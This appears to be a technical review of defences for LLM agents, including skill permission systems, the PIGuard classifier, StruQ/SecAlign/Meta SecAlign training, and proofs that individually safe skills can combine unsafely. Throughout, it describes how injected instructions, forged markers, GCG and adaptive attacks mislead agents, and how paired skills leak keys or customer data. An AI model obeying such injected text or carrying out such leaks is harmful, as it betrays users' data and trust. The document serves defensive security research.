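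The skills counted as over-privileged in the 9.6% are not necessarily malicious or harmful. Saving an unneeded log could count as over-privilege, because removing that step would not affect the result. When the problem is in a skill's instructions rather than its code, the rewritten limits presumably also work only if the model follows them.

SkillScope's larger limitation for harmful combinations is that it examines one skill at a time. The key loader has to read the settings file and the web sender has to send data, so neither action would necessarily stand out. The definition could still apply to a whole run. When a user asks the agent to post only a pass or fail, including the keys is neither authorized nor necessary. A version of SkillScope that tested pairs of skills might catch this, but Wu and colleagues did not build one.

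### SkillGuard: declaring permissions and checking each action

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes a more conventional approach, modelled on how Android handles apps. Each skill has a manifest that declares the capabilities it needs, with limits such as access to the workspace only. The harness checks every action against the current permissions and blocks unauthorized ones. For sensitive actions, the user can approve once, approve for the rest of the session, or refuse. A shell command can do almost anything, so a small additional agent first works out which capabilities the command and its scripts require.

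Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI on SkillInject, a benchmark that hides harmful instructions in skill files. SkillGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the skill's purpose, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. Task completion fell slightly on Codex CLI but not on Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. The effect on running time was mixed, because blocking an attack early sometimes saved time.

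More than half of the blended attacks that had worked before still worked. This is disappointing for a system that denies by default, but it is consistent with how these attacks work, because when a skill legitimately needs to send data, its permission to send also covers harmful messages. Pan and colleagues conclude from their errors that some high-risk permissions need narrower limits, such as lists of allowed targets.

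SkillInject puts the harmful instructions inside a skill, so these results don't show how well SkillGuard handles combinations of harmless skills. SkillGuard may handle them poorly because it keeps all of a session's permissions in one set, though it records which skill each came from. If a check accepts any permission in that set, a session with a reading skill and a sending skill can both read and send, despite their separate manifests. To keep these capabilities apart, the harness would have to identify which skill prompted each action, which is often unclear when the model has read both sets of instructions.

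### Separate permissions for subagents

Another option is for a main agent to divide a task among subagents, each with access to only certain files and tools. For example, one subagent can read files without network access, while another sends data without access to the files.

The main agent then has to decide what each subagent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses skills to teach models to make that decision. A record of a successful task shows which files an agent opened but not which ones it had to open. Skills are more informative because they often describe the tools and files for each step.

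The researchers used the model GLM-5.2 to turn skills into tasks with step-by-step procedures, and then to carry out the tasks by delegating steps to subagents with limited access. A judge model rejected runs that failed the task, broke the access limits, did not really use the skill or looked unnatural, which left 2,871 of 4,413 runs. The researchers then trained two smaller models on these runs with the procedures removed, so the models had to learn to choose permissions from the task alone.

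The table shows results in per cent for the larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. Precision measures how closely the permissions the main agent grants match what the subagent needs, and unnecessary access lowers the score. The last two rows are for the same model trained on equal amounts of other public agent data.

| Training | Tasks completed | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions |
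|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0 | 59.9 | 35.4 |
| Runs based on skills | 56.6 | 73.3 | 59.5 |
| Chain-of-Agents data | 48.1 | 55.2 | 22.4 |
| ToolMind data | 46.5 | 42.3 | 24.1 |

Tightening permissions did not reduce the number of completed tasks, at least on this benchmark. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, also improved on all three measures. The other two kinds of training slightly increased the number of completed tasks but made the permissions less precise. A model can therefore complete more tasks while giving its subagents more access than they need, and a developer who tracks only completed tasks wouldn't notice.

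A precision of 59.5% still leaves a lot of unnecessary file access. The benchmark measures the permissions granted and includes no attacks or harmful combinations, so we don't know how many violations the training would prevent. The subagents also still communicate through the main agent. If the reader returns the full settings file, the main agent can paste it into the sender's instructions, and the keys leak even though each subagent had only the access it needed. The separation helps most when the reader returns only a short answer.

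### When a task needs both reading and sending

Many useful tasks require an agent to both read and send data. An agent can't email a report without reading it first, so a harness that never allowed both in the same task would block ordinary work as well as leaks. Least privilege can reduce the number of harmful combinations, but it can't remove those whose steps a legitimate task also needs.

The usual reply is that a harness can set permissions for each task and make them narrower than "read" and "send". OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a test version of this for Codex. Users can define named profiles that, for example, let the agent edit a project but not read its .env files, and limit which web domains it can contact.

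This would work well for some of the combinations described so far. Some of the pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested leaked credentials when the agent was only asked which settings were present. The agent doesn't need an outside connection to answer that question, so a profile without network access could have prevented those leaks.

But someone has to choose the permissions, and most users probably won't write a new profile for every request. Models aren't reliable at choosing them either. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites AuthBench, a benchmark on which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't. The choice also depends on what information the harness uses. In the sales report example, permissions based only on the colleague's request might allow the agent to send the report to her and nobody else. If the harness also used the team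 notes, it would allow the partner's address too, and the leak would go ahead.

Limiting permissions to what each task needs can also fail to prevent a leak that spans two tasks, as with the backup and debugging skills. The backup task needs the credentials and the shared folder, but no network. The debugging task, perhaps a day later, needs the shared folder and the network, but not the original credentials. Each task has only the access it needs, but the debugging task still uploads the archive that the backup task left in the folder. Separate folders would prevent this, but somebody would first have to notice that the two skills share one.

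The request to review a .env file and then report a pass or fail to an outside address is even harder to secure. The agent needs to read that file and contact that address, so the tightest file and address permissions would still let it send the keys. To block the keys but allow the word "pass", the harness would need to track which data went into the message.

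## How do PIGuard, StruQ and SecAlign work?

PIGuard, StruQ and SecAlign are meant to keep hostile text from misleading an agent, whereas permissions limit what the agent can do once it has been misled. Only PIGuard is a classifier, although people often group all three together as filters. It is a separate program that reads one passage and labels it clean or injected. StruQ and SecAlign give the agent's own model extra training so that it ignores instructions in the part of its input marked as data.

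Suppose an agent opens an email that contains an injected instruction. PIGuard should flag the email, and the harness then has to drop it, warn the user or stop the task. A model hardened with StruQ or SecAlign should use the email's contents for the user's task and ignore the injected instruction, so nobody gets an alert.

### PIGuard and the problem of over-defence

Li and Liu (2024) called the classifier InjecGuard in their paper *InjecGuard*. The version published in 2025, which *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) cites, renamed it PIGuard. The figures below come from the 2024 paper.

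PIGuard builds on DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model that Li and Liu trained to output a label instead of a written reply. In their tests, it took about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds for the same task. A harness could therefore run PIGuard on every tool result without slowing the agent much. Li and Liu set the maximum input to 512 tokens, so a longer document would have to be split or truncated.

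The training data came from 20 public datasets and included 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Some formats that attackers often use, such as spreadsheet files, were rare in these datasets. Li and Liu therefore had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more examples in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files.

A classifier trained on such data can treat the word "ignore" as evidence of an attack, because many injections contain it. Li and Liu give the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAIv2, the best open classifier at the time, labelled this question an injection because it put nearly all its weight on that one word. Li and Liu use the term over-defence for when a classifier flags harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. In an agent, each such mistake could block an email or web page that the user needs.

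To measure over-defence, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a set of injections and in a set of harmless texts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and the model and people checked the sentences. The final set has 339 sentences, 113 for each number of trigger words. Because all of them are harmless, any sentence that a detector flags is a false positive.

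Li and Liu reduced over-defence in PIGuard with a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They first trained the classifier normally, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

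The retraining raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of injections detected rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing classifier on the new texts, accuracy on NotInject reached only 68.1%. The bias was apparently hard to remove once the classifier had learned it.

The table shows the percentage of texts that PIGuard and other tools labelled correctly in each of three groups, and each tool's average across the groups.

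| Tool | Harmless, with trigger words (NotInject) | Other harmless texts | Injections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 | 41.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 | 77.2 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |

PromptGuard caught nearly all injections because it flagged nearly everything, while LlamaGuard3 rarely raised a false alarm but missed most injections. Among the small classifiers, PIGuard had the best balance between catching injections and avoiding false alarms. Li and Liu say it surpassed ProtectAIv2 by 30.8%, but this is a relative figure, and the gap in average accuracy is about 20 percentage points.

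The NotInject result may also slightly overstate PIGuard's performance. Li and Liu did not train it on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 1,000 extra training texts, each around one to three suspicious words. The two sets probably resemble each other more than either resembles real emails.

Even taken at face value, these error rates would cause trouble in an agent that reads a lot. Suppose it reads 1,000 passages and ten contain injections. At the rates in the table, PIGuard would catch about eight of the ten and also flag about 141 of the 990 harmless passages, so only about one flag in twenty would mark a real attack.

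### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign form one line of work, and Sizhe Chen is the first author of all three papers. The first, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), compares prompt injection to a flaw in early payphones. The phone network sent its control signals as tones over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could phone for free by imitating one of the tones with a toy whistle. The remedy, as with databases, was to send commands and data separately.

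StruQ, short for "structured queries", applies the same remedy to language models. It has two parts, a front end and a specially trained model.

The front end is an ordinary program that takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs. It puts one reserved marker before the instruction, another before the data, and a third where the response should begin. The model still reads a single sequence of text, in which the two inputs are labelled parts.

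An attacker could try to forge a marker by typing it into a web page or an email. The front end therefore deletes any copy of a marker that it finds in the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can push the characters on either side together into a new one. (Deleting "ab" from "aabb", for example, leaves "ab".)

The model must be trained to use the markers. Chen and colleagues started from base models, which can continue a text but have not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained them on a public set of examples, each with an instruction, an answer and sometimes data. They left half of the examples unchanged so that the models would stay useful. In the other half, they inserted an instruction from a different example into the data, but left examples without data unchanged.

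Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, give an example that shows how this works. One item in the training set asks for a Python function that performs a given task. Its data is "Determine whether a number is prime", and its answer is a suitable function. Another item is the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" A training example for StruQ comes from the two like this:

1. A script adds the dinosaur question to the end of the first item's data.
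2. The front end marks the request for a Python function as the instruction, and marks the prime-number task and the dinosaur question together as data.
3. The desired answer remains the Python function, with no mention of dinosaurs.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely.

The injected question is harmless and comes from the same dataset as the real instructions, so the model can't learn to spot injections by their content and has to rely on their position. It learns to ignore misplaced instructions, whether or not they are harmful.

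In about half of the altered examples, the data also contains imitation markers and a fake answer before the new instruction, as if the model had already finished the first task. This imitates an attack that worked very well on undefended models. In a test without the front end, the strongest of six handwritten attacks succeeded 16% of the time after training on simple insertions alone, but never after training on both kinds of example.

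Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, by injecting an instruction to print a fixed phrase into 208 tasks. Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended models and at most 2% of the time against the models with StruQ. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Llama's win rate against a reference model went from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's went from 80.0% to 78.7%.

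Automated attacks were much harder to stop. One uses a second language model to keep rewriting the injection until it works. It succeeded against the hardened Llama in 9% of cases and against the hardened Mistral in 36%. Another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target model's internal calculations to search for text that makes the injection work. It succeeded in 58% of cases against Llama and 56% against Mistral. Few real attackers have the access or computing time for GCG, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a worst case.

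They think the automated attacks did better by adapting each injection to the user's instruction. Of the injections that the rewriting attack produced against StruQ, 68% were closely related to the user's request. StruQ's training data paired instructions at random, such as one about prime numbers with one about dinosaurs, so few examples had an injected instruction that looked like part of the task.

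### SecAlign: training on a preferred and a rejected answer

SecAlign keeps StruQ's separation of instructions and data and changes the training. StruQ minimises this loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = −log p(*y_w* | *x*)

Here *x* is the whole input, including the injection, and *y_w* is the desired answer. The loss falls as that answer becomes more likely, but it has no term for the answer the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a language model can produce so many different outputs that making one more likely need not make any other particular one much less likely. If the probability of the Python function rises from 1% to 2%, the extra percentage point can come from thousands of other outputs, while the answer about dinosaurs stays as likely as before.

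SecAlign therefore trains the model on both a desired and an undesired answer to the same input. In this example, the desired answer is the Python function and the undesired answer is "No, dinosaurs are extinct." Both are already in the dataset, because the undesired answer is the correct answer to the item that supplied the injection. A script can build the training set by joining pieces of text, and nobody has to write attacks or rate answers.

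The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers also use to train models on people's preferences between two answers. Its loss is:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(*y_w* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_w* | *x*)] − β log [π_θ(*y_l* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_l* | *x*)] )

- *x* is the input with the injection in its data.
- *y_w* is the desired answer, to the user's instruction.
- *y_l* is the undesired answer, to the injected instruction.
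- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* after reading *x*, and θ stands for the model's weights.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training, gives to the same answer.
- β is a constant that sets how much a change from the frozen copy counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

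Each fraction compares the model with the frozen copy of it from before training. The margin, *m*, is everything inside the outer brackets. It is positive if training has shifted the model towards the desired answer more than towards the undesired one. At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If the desired answer then stays as likely as before while the logarithm of the undesired answer's probability falls by 20, *m* becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss drops to about 0.13.

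The gradient shows how each training step changes the weights. Differentiating the loss gives:

∇L = −β σ(−*m*) [∇ log π_θ(*y_w* | *x*) − ∇ log π_θ(*y_l* | *x*)]

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which makes the desired answer more likely and the undesired answer less likely. The factor σ(−*m*) scales this change. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.88 if *m* has fallen to −2, and 0.12 once *m* has reached 2, so training corrects the model most on examples where it has drifted towards the injection. Because the correction shrinks as *m* grows, there is also less pressure on the model to move further from the frozen copy, which helps it keep its other abilities.

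The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so in principle it could fall while both answers became less likely, as long as the log probability of the undesired answer fell further. That doesn't seem to have happened with SecAlign. On Llama-7B, it lowered the average log probability of the undesired answer to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ, and Chen and colleagues report no effect on the desired answers.

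SecAlign was tested on five open models. The table shows results for the two that had already been trained to follow instructions before SecAlign was applied. It gives the highest success rate, in per cent, among three automated attacks, including GCG.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 |

Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign in the main tests, and the quality of ordinary answers did not fall. The result was impressive for 2024, since training had included none of the automated attacks.

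These tests favoured SecAlign because they always put the injection at the end of the data, where it had been in training. On SEP, a larger benchmark that varies the position, handwritten attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 6.5% of the time when the injection was at the end of the data and 11.0% when it was at the start. The tasks for measuring usefulness also contained only one legitimate instruction each, and Chen and colleagues said they did not know how SecAlign would affect tasks with several.

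### Meta SecAlign: repairing the damage to agents

An agent's input nearly always contains several legitimate instructions, some in the system prompt and some in the user's request. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the original SecAlign recipe worked badly on such inputs. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for work such as email, banking and travel. The share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% without the defence to 6.2% with it.

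One cause was that the training injections had always come last, so the model could learn to ignore the last instruction instead of checking which channel each instruction was in. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system prompt. In one run, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. A model trained with all injections at the end treated this request as the injection, so it returned an empty response.

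Meta SecAlign, from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, changes the older training recipe in two ways. First, it puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, so the model can no longer recognise them by their position. Second, it takes the training answers from the undefended version of the same model, which answers the clean task to supply the desired answer and the injected instruction alone to supply the undesired one. The older recipe used answers from a dated OpenAI model, which partly trained the new model to imitate that model's style.

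The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B as percentages. WASP tests agents that navigate websites, and InjecAgent tests whether injected text can make an agent call a harmful tool.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
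| GCG attack success, single-instruction tasks | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is weak evidence about its security, because an agent that returns nothing can't follow an attacker's instructions either. Meta SecAlign's 84.5% is surprisingly high, since hardening a model shouldn't make it so much better at ordinary work. Chen and colleagues found that the undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop. The training removed both faults, for reasons they could not determine. Other models did not show the same gain. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, completed 89.7% of AgentDojo tasks before hardening and 87.6% after.

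The hardened model was also better at treating instructions as text to edit. When asked to rewrite commands, it paraphrased 78.9% of them correctly, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. This matters for agents because many ordinary documents contain commands that the agent should summarise or edit without carrying them out.

Chen and colleagues published the weights of two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under licences that allow commercial use. The defence adds no computation when the model runs.

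### What later attacks found

All of these methods look much stronger against fixed attacks than against attackers who adapt to them. In the last row of the table, for example, GCG succeeded against Meta SecAlign in nearly half of cases. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that attacks designed around a model's architecture can break defences based on fine-tuning, which include StruQ and SecAlign.

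GCG needs access to the model's weights, which an attacker doesn't have for most commercial agents, but attackers can adapt without that access. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences, including PIGuard and Meta SecAlign, against attackers who could only watch what the agent did and revise their text. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. PIGuard and Meta SecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on that group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

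The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen from cases where the model was vulnerable. They were also arguing for a new defence of their own. Still, the developers of StruQ and Meta SecAlign found a difference in the same direction in their own tests.

He and colleagues argue that the defences they tested all depend on whether a text resembles known injections, so an attacker can keep the goal and change the wording. This is plainly true of a classifier such as PIGuard. It is less obvious for StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore every instruction in the data, whatever its wording. But training only approximates that rule, because the model learns it from a few kinds of inserted text and may not apply it to text that presents an instruction in some other way.

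Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't always help. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues used an automated attacker to generate extra training examples, but it settled on two patterns that worked and kept repeating them. After the model was trained on these examples, one unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

By 2026, Meta SecAlign had largely replaced StruQ and SecAlign in researchers' tests. In a 2026 revision of their paper, its developers state that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is not solved. The training method applies to models that answer without reasoning first, and the developers switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-27B to train and test it. Many current agents use reasoning models, and the developers expect that securing these will take a different kind of training. The evidence supports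 using these methods as one layer of protection that makes simple attacks much less likely to work, as Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended for SecAlign.

### What each method assumes

PIGuard relies on an attack being recognisable from the text that contains it. It labels one text at a time, without information about the user's request, the other texts in the context or the agent's tools. The same text therefore always gets the same label, even if it is harmless in one task and dangerous in another.

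StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign assume that trusted instructions and untrusted data can be separated. The harness has to know which texts to trust and put each in the right channel, and the data must not contain any instruction that the agent needs to follow. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues say that Meta SecAlign cannot protect an agent that has to work out which part of its input to obey. They did not test attacks that spread mutually reinforcing injections across several messages.

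A web page or an email usually fits this assumption, but a skill consists of instructions that the agent is meant to follow. If a developer marked the whole skill as data, a perfectly hardened model would ignore it. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark used to test SkillGuard, points out that a defence for skills would instead have to judge whether any of the instructions are bad. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* adds that preference training has no clean signal to learn from here.

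## Why can a check on each input not see a harmful combination?

PIGuard, StruQ, SecAlign and skill scanners are per-input checks, because they judge or treat a text regardless of what the agent will combine it with. Better training can make such a check more accurate, but some harmful combinations would get past even a perfect one, as a case with only four combinations proves.

### Four combinations, one of them harmful

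Suppose a task uses two skills. Skill A reads either secrets, such as API keys, or public files, such as a price list. Skill B either sends what it receives to an outside address or saves it in a local folder.

| | B sends data out | B saves data locally |
|---|---|---|
| **A reads secrets** | Harmful | Harmless |
| **A reads public files** | Harmless | Harmless |

A check on individual skills accepts or rejects each of the four skills regardless of which skill it will be combined with, and the agent can use a combination only if both skills pass. To let users back up their keys locally, the check must accept the skill that reads secrets. To let them publish the price list, it must accept the skill that sends data out. The agent can then combine these two skills to leak the keys. The check can block the leak only by rejecting one of them, which also blocks either the backup or the publishing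 of the price list.

A check that accepts skills with some probability has the same problem. Suppose it lets each harmless combination through at least 95% of the time. It then rejects the secret reader and the sender at most 5% of the time each, so the chance that it rejects at least one of them is at most 10%. The harmful combination therefore gets through at least 90% of the time.

The check could instead give each skill a risk score, and the harness could block any pair whose total exceeds a limit. If reading secrets and sending data each score one point and the limit is one, only the harmful pair is blocked. This works, but the harness is then checking the pair as well as each skill.

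Adding scores also fails when the right recipient depends on the data. Suppose an agent prepares accounts for two clients and may send each client only its own. The two permitted pairs of accounts and address use each set of accounts once and each address once. The two forbidden pairs do the same, so their combined score equals that of the permitted pairs, whatever the individual scores are. If both permitted pairs stay within the limit, at least one forbidden pair does too. The harness has to compare the accounts with the address to allow only the permitted pairs.

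The proof assumes that people want both of the harmless combinations that rejecting an input could block. If nobody needs a particular agent to send anything out, the check can reject every sender without blocking anything people want. The proof also assumes that the check can only accept or reject an input. A developer could instead rewrite the sender so that it posts only to addresses the user has approved for that data, though the skill would then have to look up those approvals during the task.

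### Zhou's theorems and the 56 new sequences

Zhou and colleagues generalize this argument using their capability spaces. A skill's capability space consists of the ordered sequences that its capabilities allow. Both skills in a safe pair must be safe, but two safe skills can form an unsafe pair because together they allow sequences that neither allows alone. A pair of individually safe skills is unsafe exactly when at least one of these new sequences is unsafe. A check that examines only each skill's own sequences misses the new ones.

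As mentioned earlier, two skills with two capabilities each have four sequences apiece but 64 together. Suppose one skill can list folders and read files, and the other can format text and send data. The 64 sequences are made up of:

- 4 sequences of one capability
- 4 × 3 = 12 sequences of two
- 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sequences of three
- 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 sequences of four

Eight of these belong to one skill or the other, so 56 are new.

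However, most of the 56 are harmless. Of these, 38 include both reading files and sending data, and reading comes first in half of those. So only 19 could leak a file that the agent has just read, and many of those would be harmless in practice because most files aren't secret. The 56 shows how much the individual checks leave unexamined, but it doesn't measure danger. In the study's tests with plain requests, even pairs chosen to cause a particular harm did so only 17.0% of the time.

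The theorems also follow almost directly from the definitions, since the space defined for a pair of skills includes everything that each skill can do. Their relevance therefore depends on whether the definitions describe real agents.

The definition of the check fits well, since scanners do inspect one package at a time. The assumption that a second skill can only add behaviour is less realistic. It may be true of what an agent could do, but a skill that tells the agent to confirm every recipient would make some harmful actions less likely. In the control test by Wang and colleagues, models complied with a harmful request most often when they had no skills. An agent could therefore behave safely with its full set of skills even though one of them would cause harm alone, so the claim that a safe whole has safe parts applies only to what an agent could do, not to what it is likely to do.

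### Spera's capability graphs

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result with a capability hypergraph, where an arrow can start from several capabilities and applies only if the agent has all of them. In an ordinary graph, an arrow means that having one capability is enough to gain another, so the graph can't show that an agent needs two capabilities together. In an example about booking a trip to Paris, the agent can optimise the price only once it has the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

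The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the agent can reach from that set. Computing it means starting with the set and adding whatever the applicable arrows lead to until there is nothing new to add. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The proof needs only three capabilities and one arrow. In terms of the earlier key leak, the arrow leads from "read keys" and "send data" together to "leak keys", which is forbidden:

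cl({read keys}) = {read keys}

cl({send data}) = {send data}

cl({read keys, send data}) = {read keys, send data, leak keys}

The two capabilities are unsafe only in combination. This couldn't happen in an ordinary graph, because any path to "leak keys" would start from a single capability, and any skill with that capability could leak the keys alone.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. This matches the one-way implication in Zhou's theorems and relies on the same assumption that adding a capability never removes another. A complete list of the minimal unsafe sets would therefore be enough to identify every unsafe set. Wang and colleagues' ten forbidden patterns are roughly a handwritten list of this kind, although some of the patterns contain others.

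The paper acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately simple and that researchers in logic and security already knew of the phenomenon. Its contribution is to apply the idea to agents. It also claims that deciding whether a given set is one of the smallest unsafe sets is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. This looks like a mistake, because one can decide it by computing the closure of the set and then the closure with each member removed in turn, and the paper's own algorithm computes each closure quickly. The main theorem doesn't depend on this claim.

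Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks to test how often capabilities depend on each other in this way. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several capabilities together. Such dependencies are evidently common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't show how often they lead to harm. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem proves safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but can't be used to predict how often this happens in a real registry.

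### The same problem in older systems

Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s while working on military systems shared by people with different clearances. One standard for such systems, noninterference, requires that the actions of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance can see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each meet this standard on their own and violate it when connected.

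Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, gives a simple example of how a secure device can become insecure. The device takes two secret inputs, H1 and H2, and encrypts them with a random key R. It publishes the result, L:

L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Because R is random, L reveals nothing about the inputs. The device also sends R to a separate secret output, and it is provably secure on its own.

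Now suppose someone connects the secret output to the second secret input, so that H2 is equal to R. Comparing a bit with itself always gives 0, so the two copies of R cancel out:

L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1

The public output is now the secret. Someone inspecting the new connection would see only a secret output leading into a secret input, which looks proper.

Anderson also describes a case involving official approvals. US rules at the time allowed a system with a certain security rating to handle data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret. No system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret data. But connecting one system of each kind at the Secret level created a path from Top Secret to Unclassified, even though both approvals were correct.

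Some security properties still hold when systems are combined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness. If every system in a collection has it, the connected whole has it too. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference also holds when there is no feedback, meaning that no output returns to an earlier input. They also gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that feedback generally causes problems for properties of this kind, but that separability, the complete independence of secret and public activity, still holds with feedback.

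This older work therefore doesn't rule out checking parts separately, since secure parts can make a secure whole if each part meets a strict enough standard and the connections follow suitable rules. Skills are far from meeting these conditions. Their scanners look for malicious content or dangerous capabilities, which is a much weaker test than noninterference. An agent also has many feedback loops, because every tool result returns to the model and influences its next call. A standard as strict as separability would prevent leaks, but it would also stop an agent from using private information in anything it sends, including most replies to email.

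### What this means for PIGuard, StruQ and SecAlign

In the sales report example, a skill, a note in memory and a colleague's request together lead the agent to send a customer list to an outside partner. A "clean" label from PIGuard would be correct for each of the three texts, since none of them contains an attack.

More training would not change this. Suppose the harness loads the note with the partner's address in 100 sessions, and in five of them the report includes the customer list. PIGuard gives the note the same label every time, so it either passes the note and misses five leaks, or flags it and raises 95 false alarms. Training can change which label the note gets, but the label will still be the same in all 100 sessions. A check on the skill or the request has the same limit, because both would be harmless if the note had an internal address.

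StruQ and SecAlign would fail to stop the key leak for a different reason. The harness would put the contents of the .env file in the data channel, but the file contains only settings and keys, so there is no instruction for the hardened model to ignore. The instructions to review the file and post a result come from the user and the skills, and the model is supposed to follow them. Chen and colleagues designed StruQ to protect a trusted prompt from untrusted data, but here the trusted instructions are enough to produce the leak.

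More training of the kind SecAlign uses is unlikely to help, because in each of its training examples the undesired answer responds to an instruction that a script inserted into the data. An agent that posts the keys is carrying out the user's own request in a bad way, without any inserted instruction.

Memory often arrives as trusted text too, because many harnesses load it into the system prompt. Moving it to the data channel would help against planted instructions, but it wouldn't stop the sales report leak. The partner's address is a fact, and a hardened model can still use facts from the data channel to carry out the user's task.

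All three defences can help when the combination includes a hostile text, such as the phishing email that told an agent to send out contract amounts. If an attacker uses an injection to connect two harmless skills, these defences may detect the injection.

### The same instruction under two policies

Schmotz and colleagues argue that because skills contain instructions anyway, the question is whether any of those instructions are bad. They therefore call defences such as Meta SecAlign "inherently not applicable" to attacks through skills.

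The SkillInject benchmark tests this with 23 skills and 202 pairs of an injected instruction and a user task. In 76 pairs, the instruction is obviously harmful, such as telling the agent to delete the user's files. In the other 126, it could be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances. For example, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to copy every edited file to a central server, which could be a company's normal backup or a way to steal its documents.

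The researchers settled which it is by adding a policy to the agent's system prompt. One version authorized the backups, so the agent was supposed to make them. The other prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations, so making the backup was a security failure. Because the skill was identical in both cases, a scanner that reads only the skill can't get both right.

Without either policy, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these ambiguous instructions. The table shows how the policies changed the average for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5.

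| Policy in the system prompt | Instructions carried out (%) | Ideal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | Unclear |
| Action prohibited | 26.1 | 0 |
| Action authorized | 43.1 | 100 |

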